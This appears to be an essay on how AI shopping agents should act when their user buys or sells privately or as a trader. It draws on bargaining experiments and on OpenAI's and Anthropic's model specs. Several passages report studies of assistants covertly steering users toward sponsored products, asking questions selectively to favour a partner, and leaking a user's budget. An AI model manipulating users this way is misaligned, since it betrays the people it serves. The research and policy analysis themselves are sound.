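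Even good instructions can cost the user money. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had a buying agent discuss headphones with a seller's agent in 720 trials. In half the trials, the buying agent had a description of its user, such as a consultant who flies a lot, but no budget. In the other half, it had a secret budget but no description. A third AI system then read the conversation and guessed the most the user would pay, on a scale from $50 to $500. Its guesses rose almost dollar for dollar with the true figure when the buying agent had the description, but by only 21 cents per dollar when it had the secret budget.

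The agent in the first group followed its instructions, but it shopped as a frequent flyer would, so the user could still be recognized as one after the researchers removed the personal details from the transcript. The trials didn't show sellers charging more, but a shop could use such a guess to raise its price. To prevent this, Maya would have to tell her agent less about herself, which would leave it with less information about what she wants.

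Zhu and colleagues found that agents bargained less when they had more to spend, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the largest and smallest average discounts. Given a budget 20% above the retail price, some of the older models told the seller their budget and then paid more than the retail price. Telling a human assistant to spend "up to 800 euros, to be safe" is a sensible precaution, and few people would guess that the same instruction makes an agent bargain badly.

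This suggests dividing responsibility for a single purchase. Maya chose the 600-euro figure, so she can fairly bear the consequences if it was more than she could afford. The supplier chose the model, and may have chosen a cheap one. Even models from the same company can perform very differently. In Chen and colleagues' 26 tasks with dishonest sellers, GPT-6 Astra passed all of them and GPT-6 Luna passed two. A shop that merely has a better bargainer has done nothing wrong, because neither side of an ordinary sale has to protect the other from a poor price.

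### Whether the user would have done better alone

People do not clearly bargain better by themselves, which weakens the argument that anyone who lets software bargain has accepted these risks. Qian and Zhu (2026) compared 216 people with several leading models in the same bargaining games, and the two groups achieved similar total gains. The models made more concessions, while people proposed trades they considered fair, which others rejected more often.

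People don't necessarily bargain better when they keep the final say over an AI's suggestions. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three. They could get recommendations from an AI adviser, have an AI coach comment on their own ideas, or let an AI delegate act for them. The adviser was the favourite of 44% and the delegate of only 19%. Yet the groups' total gains rose significantly only with the delegate, because people with an adviser or coach often changed or ignored good suggestions.

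That measure adds up a whole group's gains, so it doesn't show that each person got a better deal by delegating. But it is evidence against treating delegation as careless in itself. It also suggests that requiring Maya to approve every purchase would sometimes make her worse off, though that rule would have prevented the 1,100-euro dishwasher purchase.

### Whether users notice a bad deal

The people with weaker agents in Anthropic's experiment did not seem to realise it. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run, a difference that could easily be chance. One employee could easily notice that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, but people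 cannot see the $2.45 that a better agent would have saved them.

A loss of $2.45 may have been too small to care about. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined the more troubling question of whether people notice when an assistant is working for someone else. They had 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot based on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored.

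| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine placed them near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot showed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

When the chatbot tried to persuade people without a warning, fewer than a quarter said they had noticed any steering. The label and the warning did not significantly reduce the effect. This raises doubts about the European Commission's proposal that an agent with a conflict of interest should disclose it and ask the user to confirm. Maya might read the disclosure, confirm anyway, and appear to have accepted the risk. The experiment didn't test that exact procedure, which would interrupt a purchase more than a label does.

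It is also unclear how much harm the persuasion did. Readers could exchange their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by only about five percentage points. Many may have been happy with their book, and a buyer may likewise be happy with a sponsored dishwasher. But choosing a novel is partly a matter of taste, and someone who overpays for a dishwasher loses money even if she likes it.

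A supplier could steer its users without making dishonest recommendations. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses simulated shoppers to study an assistant that asks mainly about a sponsored product's strengths. Suppose Maya's agent asks how quiet her dishwasher should be but never asks about running costs. She answers truthfully, the agent follows her answers, and she gets a quiet machine that uses a lot of electricity. If she read the whole log, she would find sensible questions and an honest recommendation. The simulation shows that the method can work, but it doesn't show whether any supplier uses it.

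If users don't notice bad deals, a system that relies on their complaints will miss most of the problem. Maya has 14 days to return the dishwasher, but she may see no reason to if she doesn't know the deal was bad. The supplier can compare thousands of purchases to see whether its agent pays too much or favours a partner, and a regulator could run the same tests from outside. The supplier's ability to detect problems that users miss is a better argument for imposing duties on it than the size of any single loss, which will often be a few euros.

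### From laboratory markets to real purchases

Most of the detailed results come from models that suppliers have since replaced.

| Experiment | Models | Size | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Nine, all superseded | About 20,000 negotiations | Another model estimated the wholesale costs and judged when the two sides had a deal |
| Allouah and colleagues | Three main models, all superseded | Nearly 4,000 choices per model | One page of products, and no human comparison |
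| Bansal and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and older or smaller models | Up to 400 agents, five runs each | Invented customers and businesses |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, both superseded | 69 people, 782 deals over four runs | Volunteers trading with colleagues |
| Salvi and colleagues | Five, including GPT-5.2 | 2,012 people | Free e-books, and the user made the final choice |
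| Chen and colleagues | Twelve, mostly current | 960 payment runs | Tiny purchases of data, with one run per task |

Chen and colleagues show that the best models now handle payments well, but their agents mostly dealt with quoted prices and did not haggle. Their company, BlockRun, also runs the service that connected the agents to the models. None of the newer studies uses the latest models to repeat Microsoft's first-offer experiment or Anthropic's comparison of strong and weak agents. Those models would probably do better, though the gap between Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on repeat charges shows that new models aren't always careful.

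The experiments also test models more than products. Most of the tested agents had only a short set of instructions, whereas Muse has a second agent that checks what the first one sends out, so a real product might make fewer mistakes. It might also make mistakes that no experiment included, because real suppliers have commercial partners and real sellers can keep adjusting their tactics until one works. Visa's shopping trips were closer to what Maya does, and just over half ended well, but they measured whether the product was suitable, not whether the agent got a good price.

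Unlike a court, researchers decide in advance what each buyer wants and what the product is worth to that buyer, so they can calculate exactly how much a poor agent lost. They can also run the same purchase again with a better model. Maya can show that her agent spent 1,100 euros when her limit was 600. But if it paid 590, she would have to prove that a competent agent would have got the same machine for 560, from a shop that may since have changed its prices and its own agent.

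## Should an agent behave differently when its user acts for business?

A personal agent should be equally honest whether its user acts privately or for business. A business purpose should change other things, such as when the agent asks for approval, what it tells customers about the seller, and which records it keeps. The law leaves much of this open, including how Maya's agent should reply when a shop asks for the highest price she would pay. For now, the companies that train the models decide most of these questions, in published rules that contain very little about business use.

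### Whose instructions count

OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers around the world have begun to publish such documents but have little independent guidance on how to write them.

Both companies rank the people who can instruct a model. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) puts the company's own rules first, then instructions from the "developer", a customer that builds an application on the model, and then those from the user. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the revision of 29 October 2026 left this order essentially unchanged. If a company builds a shopping agent on OpenAI's model and tells it to buy only from certain shops, Maya can't overrule that.

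Anthropic calls the builder an "operator". Under its constitution, as published in January 2026, Claude is meant to treat an operator much like a fairly trusted employer, and a user like a fairly trusted adult member of the public. An operator can restrict what users may do or give them more freedom. Operators are defined by their role in the conversation, so a private person can be one. If Maya writes the standing instructions for her own Claude agent and then chats with it, she is both operator and user. OpenAI also recognises that one person can be both, and says its model has "no way of knowing" whether a developer's application has a separate end user.

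The line between operator and user therefore runs across the line between private and business use:

| | Acting privately | Acting for business |
|---|---|---|
| User only | Maya buys a dishwasher through an app | An employee orders one through the same app |
| Operator and user | Maya builds an agent to shop for her flat | Maya builds one to shop for her translation studio |

It makes sense that Maya has more control over an agent she built, because the ranking stops users from overriding the builder's limits, and here those limits are her own. But the model can't infer from her rank why she is buying, and her rank doesn't affect whether she is a deployer under the AI Act.

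Under the 2025 Model Spec, text from a website or another program carries no authority, so if the shop's agent writes "accept 640 euros", Maya's agent should read that as an offer, not an instruction. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Claude should help the people it works with or for without deceiving anyone. In a negotiation, that means being honest and considerate to the other side without representing its interests. According to Lawfare, the constitution's values override any other instructions from Anthropic or a user, so Maya can't simply order Claude to lie to the shop.

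OpenAI's revised rules are less specific about counterparties, at least in outline. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists "care" among the five values and explains it as attending to the people a model's work affects and following relevant social and professional norms. An agent could apply this to a shop's employee, but it would have to work out what those norms require when negotiating the price of a dishwasher.

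### Saying that it is an AI

People may act differently if they know they are talking to software. A salesperson might not spend twenty minutes building rapport with a program. This is true whether Maya is buying the dishwasher for her flat or her studio, so an agent's duty to say that it is software shouldn't depend on her purpose. Article 50 of the AI Act likewise applies to providers regardless of who their customers are. In Britain, the CMA tells businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with AI if this might affect the customer's decisions.

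In 2018, California passed a law against using bots to deceive people online. It applies when someone uses a bot to communicate with a person in California and intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The purpose must be to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote. A clear and conspicuous disclosure protects the bot's user from liability.

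The Californian law puts the duty on whoever uses the bot, including private individuals. Maya could therefore break it through a purchase that creates no obligations for her under the EU's AI Act. But the law requires an intent to deceive, so she would not break it merely because her agent failed to mention that it was software. It also defines a bot as an automated account whose actions are all, or substantially all, not the work of a person. If the agent writes from the email address Maya uses every day, a court might not consider the account a bot.

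A good norm should be broader than that law. The agent should say it is an AI at the start of any real conversation with a person, and should never deny it. The constitution's best-known rule on this point, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, forbids denying it to "a user who sincerely wants to know". A salesperson who writes to Maya's agent is not its user, so that rule doesn't protect them. The constitution's general rule against deceiving people does, but suppliers that copy only the narrower wording would leave the salesperson unprotected.

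Shops may block agents or quote them higher prices, so disclosing that an agent is buying could cost a private buyer or a company money. In both cases, a rule against unfair treatment of agents would be a better answer than concealment. The case for withholding the user's identity is stronger. The European Commission wants agents to disclose this too, but an agent that asks twenty shops for a price doesn't need to give them all Maya's name. She can reasonably stay anonymous until she orders. A company's agent should name the company much earlier, especially when it is selling, because customers need to know whom they are dealing with.

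An agent can also get this wrong without any motive to deceive. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Claude, while running an office vending machine for Anthropic in 2025, offered to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Written rules alone can't prevent such mistakes, so suppliers have to test for them.

### Bargaining without lying

Maya will pay up to 600 euros. If an employee asks for her limit, the agent can decline to say and offer 560, but it shouldn't claim that her limit is 560.

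Many human negotiators would say exactly that, and few would call it a lie. The conduct rules for American lawyers forbid false statements of material fact, but under the American Bar Association's commentary, statements about what a client would accept ordinarily don't count as such, because negotiators don't take them literally. On this view, an agent that refuses to bluff protects nobody and gets its user a worse price.

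The convention works among people who know it. But an agent may deal with a professional buyer in the morning and a pensioner selling a washing machine in the afternoon, and it can't reliably tell which of them takes its words literally. It can also bluff thousands of people a day. If agents bluffed routinely, people would stop believing honest statements such as "she really can't go above 600", which would hurt buyers with small budgets most.

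Keeping a limit secret without lying takes some care. Suppose the employee asks whether 590 euros is more than Maya can pay. If the agent says yes whenever that is true and declines to answer otherwise, the employee can infer from a refusal that she can pay it. The agent therefore has to decline every such question, even when the honest answer would help Maya. It also has to avoid revealing the limit indirectly, which the agents in Alavi and Nozari's experiment failed to do when they shopped in character.

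None of this changes when Maya buys for her studio. Selling is different, because the law often lets a private seller withhold information that a trader must disclose. In England, someone selling her old dishwasher privately can often say nothing about a worn pump, as long as she doesn't misdescribe the machine. A trader who leaves out important information may be committing an unfair practice. So the agent needs to know whether Maya is selling privately or as a trader before it decides what it may leave out, though it may not say anything false in either case.

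### When to ask first

An agent should ask its user before a purchase if the expected loss from a mistake, *p* × *L*, is greater than *c*, the amount she would pay to avoid being interrupted. Here *p* is the chance that the purchase is wrong, and *L* is the money she couldn't get back if it were.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a 590-euro dishwasher won't fit. If it is for Maya's flat, she can send it back for 60 euros, so the expected loss is 6 euros. If it is only for her studio, she has no statutory right to change her mind and might have to resell it at a loss of 250 euros, so the expected loss is 25 euros. If she would pay 10 euros to avoid being asked, the agent should check with her before buying the studio's dishwasher but buy the one for her flat without asking.

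These numbers are invented, and no agent will know *p* exactly, but they show that a business purpose matters here because it makes mistakes harder to undo. An agent may therefore need to ask a small trader more questions than a household making the same purchase, although suppliers might assume the opposite because traders are supposed to be experienced.

The revised Model Spec supports the same conclusion without mentioning business. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive. In OpenAI's example, an agent that automatically pays bills asks before paying if a payee's bank details have changed. Changed details are a common sign of invoice fraud in both households and companies. Mowshowitz adds that the model should check when it expects that a person might not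 endorse their own request on reflection, but that it should warn them rather than substitute its own judgement.

OpenAI also makes personal agents, called dots. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes how users give dots goals and define what they can do alone, with a separate check before a dot acts. These controls suit Maya, who is risking her own money, but an employee is risking her company's. If the company lets her spend 500 euros without a signature, her agent should keep to that limit even when she tells it to spend 900.

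This is more pressing now that the Model Spec lets users explicitly override the rule that a model should control and communicate its side effects. Previously, nobody could override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports a Claude model's assessment that it makes no practical difference. Letting people waive a safeguard seems fine for private purchases. In a company, whoever is accountable for the result should decide whether to waive it, and a supplier can arrange this by putting the company's limits in the operator's instructions.

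### Site rules and traders' duties

If a site bans agents, Maya's agent should stop and tell her, whether or not the purchase is for business. She can then place the order herself, ask the site for permission or go elsewhere. The agent shouldn't disguise itself to get past a block. OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) warn users that some websites may not support purchases by agents. They also warn that approving a purchase doesn't confirm the order, so users should look for the shop's own confirmation.

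Mowshowitz reports that the revised Model Spec also prohibits the model from getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. If a shop's ban counts as such a restriction, Maya's agent couldn't hire another company's agent to get around it either.

An agent should treat business use differently only where the site's rules do. Amazon, for example, limits ordinary customer accounts to personal use, so an agent that knows Maya is buying goods to resell should tell her to get a business account, even if Amazon would never notice.

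Licences, mandatory disclosures and records depend much more on the user's role. Some cities require people who let a flat to tourists to show a registration number in the listing. If Maya's agent knows that her city requires a number and that she has none, it should refuse to publish the listing. In 2025 OpenAI listed avoiding violations of law among the rules that no user can override, and according to Mowshowitz the new version emphasises this more. If the agent is unsure whether the requirement applies to her, it should say so and let her decide. An agent that refused whenever the law was unclear would be useless to small traders, who constantly deal with unclear law and have no legal department to ask.

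| Norm | Private buyer | Small trader | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying that it is an AI | At the start of a conversation with a person, and whenever anyone asks | The same, with the trader's name when selling | The same, with the company's name from the start |
| Honesty in bargaining | No lies, but the top price can stay secret | The same, and tell consumers what the law requires | As for a small trader, with staff checking what the agent tells customers |
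| Authority and large commitments | Ask before buying what is costly for the household or impossible to return | Ask sooner, since mistakes are harder to undo | Follow the company's approval limits, even against an employee's wishes |
| Obeying a site's rules | Stop at a ban and tell the user | The same, and check that the account allows business use | The same, and get permission for regular access |
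| Licences, disclosures and records | Seldom relevant, but flag sales that begin to look like trade | Flag what is missing, refuse what is clearly illegal, keep records | Refer doubts to the responsible staff, keep full records |

### Loyalty to the user

An agent that asks the right questions may still serve someone other than its user. The Loyal Agents project, run jointly by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports and Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, aims to develop agents that owe the consumer duties of loyalty and care, like those a trustee owes a beneficiary. The European Commission's proposed Article 26 and the European Law Institute's model rules address part of the same problem by requiring suppliers to disclose conflicts of interest.

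Noam Kolt, who co-wrote *Regulating AI Agents*, gives the theory behind such proposals in an earlier article, *Governing AI Agents*. Kolt uses agency law and the economics of delegation to describe three problems: the agent has information its user lacks, it has discretion in how to carry out instructions, and it may not be loyal. The usual remedies are to give an agent incentives, monitor it and punish it for misconduct. Kolt doubts that these will work well on AI agents, because their decisions are hard to interpret and they act very fast and on a huge scale. The article therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure based on inclusivity, visibility and liability. Very roughly, agents should take account of people besides their users, outsiders should be able to see what agents do, and someone should be held responsible for the harm they cause.

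Developers have made promises that resemble a duty of loyalty. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the Model Spec commits the company to optimising its models' responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on its site that doesn't benefit the user. But a promise about how a company trains its model doesn't bind another company that builds a shop's assistant on that model. It is also unclear whether Maya could enforce such a promise, whereas a beneficiary can take a trustee to court.

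Loyalty matters for business users too, though a large company can write it into its contract with the agent's supplier and check the results. Maya can do neither, at home or in her studio, so a law that protected only consumers would leave out many people who need protection. When an employee uses the agent for work, it also has to be loyal to the right person. If a dishwasher seller offers gift vouchers with each order, the employee might want the agent to choose that seller, but the agent should serve the employer, who is paying for the dishwashers.

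An agent's loyalty to its user doesn't justify lying to the shop. A good lawyer is loyal to a client but still must not mislead the court. Kolt's inclusivity principle seems to require something similar, although the article leaves open how much weight an agent should give to people it doesn't work for.

### Role, effect or one standard for all

One view is that an agent should act according to its user's legal role, treating Maya as a consumer or a trader depending on which she is. This would keep its conduct consistent with the law, and traders already have to know their duties. But Maya can be a consumer under one law and not under another, so the agent would need to settle her role under each law, and such questions have taken the Court of Justice several judgments.

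Another view is that an agent's conduct should depend on the stakes and the effect on others. An agent would take more care when rejecting applicants for a nanny's job than when buying paper clips for a company. This fits the reasons for having norms, and the agent can often judge the effect without knowing the user's purpose. However, compliance is harder to test, because a regulator can check whether an agent said it was an AI but can less easily check whether it took enough care over a rejected applicant. The agent would also be making moral judgements about its user's affairs, which users may resent.

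Anthropic accepts some of that risk. It says it generally prefers broad principles to specific rules because rules can work badly in situations nobody foresaw, though it admits that rules are more predictable and easier to test. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's approach still relies more on rules of action, but OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also calls for models to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what to do in difficult cases.

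The remaining view is that an agent should behave the same for everyone and that the supplier should take over the legal duties. Everyone would know what to expect, and the supplier could pay for compliance out of its revenue from millions of users. This works for duties a supplier can perform, such as making the agent identify itself, but not for a trader's duties to customers. If Maya sells ten dishwashers, her buyers need an address for returns and someone to repair a faulty pump, and Meta or OpenAI won't provide either. A supplier liable for these duties would probably ban business use, and the ban would hurt small traders and be hard to enforce.

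None of these views works for all five norms. The norms on honesty and on disclosing that the agent is an AI should be the same for every user, because the person on the other side always has the same interest in the truth. Whether an agent asks its user before acting should depend on the stakes. Only the duties that the law places specifically on traders should depend on the user's legal role. With this division, an agent needs to know that role less often, but it still needs to in some cases.

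### When the agent doesn't know

An agent often can't tell whether its user is acting for business. Maya tells it to "buy a dishwasher" without saying whether she is buying as a consumer. The same agent may handle both her private email and her invoices. Gardhouse and colleagues think the AI Act doesn't adequately address the privacy problems of agents that move between personal and professional contexts.

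The simplest solution is to ask the user whether a purchase is for home or work. This takes a few seconds, and the answer could later help Maya prove that she was a consumer. The agent should ask only when the answer would change what it does next, so it might never need to ask about an ordinary dishwasher from an ordinary shop. If it asked before every purchase, the question would soon become a nuisance, and people would click whichever answer came first. Some users would also lie, and others wouldn't know the answer, because a desk can be for both.

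The agent could instead infer whether Maya is a trader from her emails, her bank account or the number of things she sells. This is more convenient, but the agent would have to search her private life for evidence of her legal status, and a record labelling her "probably a trader" could harm her if a tax authority or a hacker obtained it. Under the revised Model Spec, according to KIberblick, a model shouldn't use context just because it is available, and should keep what a user told it separate from what it inferred. Information that fits in a private reply may be out of place in a message to someone else. In OpenAI's example, a draft to a user's colleagues must not reveal the pregnancy she mentioned earlier. By the same reasoning, an agent that has guessed Maya is a trader shouldn't tell a shop.

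Inferring whether a user is a trader will also often produce the wrong answer. Suppose that 1,000 users each sell ten things in a year, and 100 of them are traders. A system that recognises 90% of the traders and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag 90 traders and 90 private people, so half of its flags would be wrong. That is accurate enough to justify asking a flagged user whether they are a trader, but not to justify treating them as a business without asking.

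The third option is to apply the stricter norm to everyone. This has little downside for honesty, and it requires no private information. But for other norms it is hard to say which treatment is stricter. If the agent presented Maya as a business, she might lose the right to return the dishwasher or to sue in her home courts. If it gave her buyers a trader's guarantees when she was only clearing out a cellar, she would take on obligations that the law does not impose on her. And an agent that asked a household for approval as often as it asked a company would be much less useful.

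The least burdensome workable approach is probably for the agent to be honest with everyone, infer as little as possible about whether its user is acting for business, and ask once the facts suggest that the answer matters.

### The tenth dishwasher

Suppose Maya's agent has bought and resold nine discounted dishwashers for her since spring. Each was bought for about 390 euros and sold for 450, leaving about 60 euros before her other expenses. The agent has listed them under the private-seller setting, so the platform tells buyers that they have no right to return the goods. Maya now tells the agent to list a tenth.

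Maya has told the agent "sell this dishwasher" ten times, and it has inferred that she is trading. It may be right, since the goods are alike and she buys them to resell, but ten sales don't settle her status. She might be selling them for a neighbour who renovates flats. If the agent saved a note that she is a trader, it would be recording a guess as something she had told it.

The agent should hold the new listing, ask whether she is selling these machines as a business, and explain why it is asking. If she is a trader, her buyers can return the dishwashers within 14 days, and her listings must say who she is. Holding the listing for an hour does her little harm, whereas another incorrect listing could mislead another buyer. The agent should let any sale she has already agreed to go ahead, because cancelling it would break a promise to the buyer over something the agent only suspects.

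A good agent would have told Maya earlier that her sales would be reported to the tax authorities. EU platforms must report sellers whose sales exceed 2,000 euros a year, and Maya's dishwashers sold for 450 euros each, so the fifth took her past that threshold. Being reported doesn't mean she owes tax or is a trader, but most people would want to know, and the agent could have mentioned it without accusing her of anything.

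What happens next depends on her answer:

- If she says it is a business, the agent should prepare a proper listing, suggest a business account and start keeping records of her sales. It should also check whether its own supplier's consumer terms allow this work. She may now be a deployer under the AI Act, though for selling dishwashers that would add very little to what she has to do.
- If she says the machines belong to her neighbour, the agent should ask whether the neighbour is a trader, because the buyers may then be dealing with a business through her.
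- If she doesn't know, the agent can show her the factors that courts consider and offer a listing that includes returns. She would lose some money if she turned out to be a private seller, but she wouldn't be misleading anyone.
- If she says it is a business but wants to keep the private setting to avoid returns, the agent should refuse to use that setting. It would be telling buyers something false about their rights.

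The agent shouldn't report its user to the platform or the authorities. It could easily be wrong about whether she counts as a business, and people would stop trusting personal agents with their affairs if the agents informed on them. The platform doesn't need the agent's report, because it can count her sales itself.

The first nine buyers are harder to deal with. If Maya was a trader all along and never told them about their right to return the machines, they may still have that right. The agent could easily write to all of them, but it would be admitting a breach on her behalf that a court might not find, and she could owe more than 4,000 euros in refunds. It should tell her about the problem, suggest that she get advice, offer to draft the messages, and let her decide whether to send them. If one of the nine asks whether the dishwasher can go back, the agent must not answer that private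 sales are final when it has good reason to think this one wasn't private.
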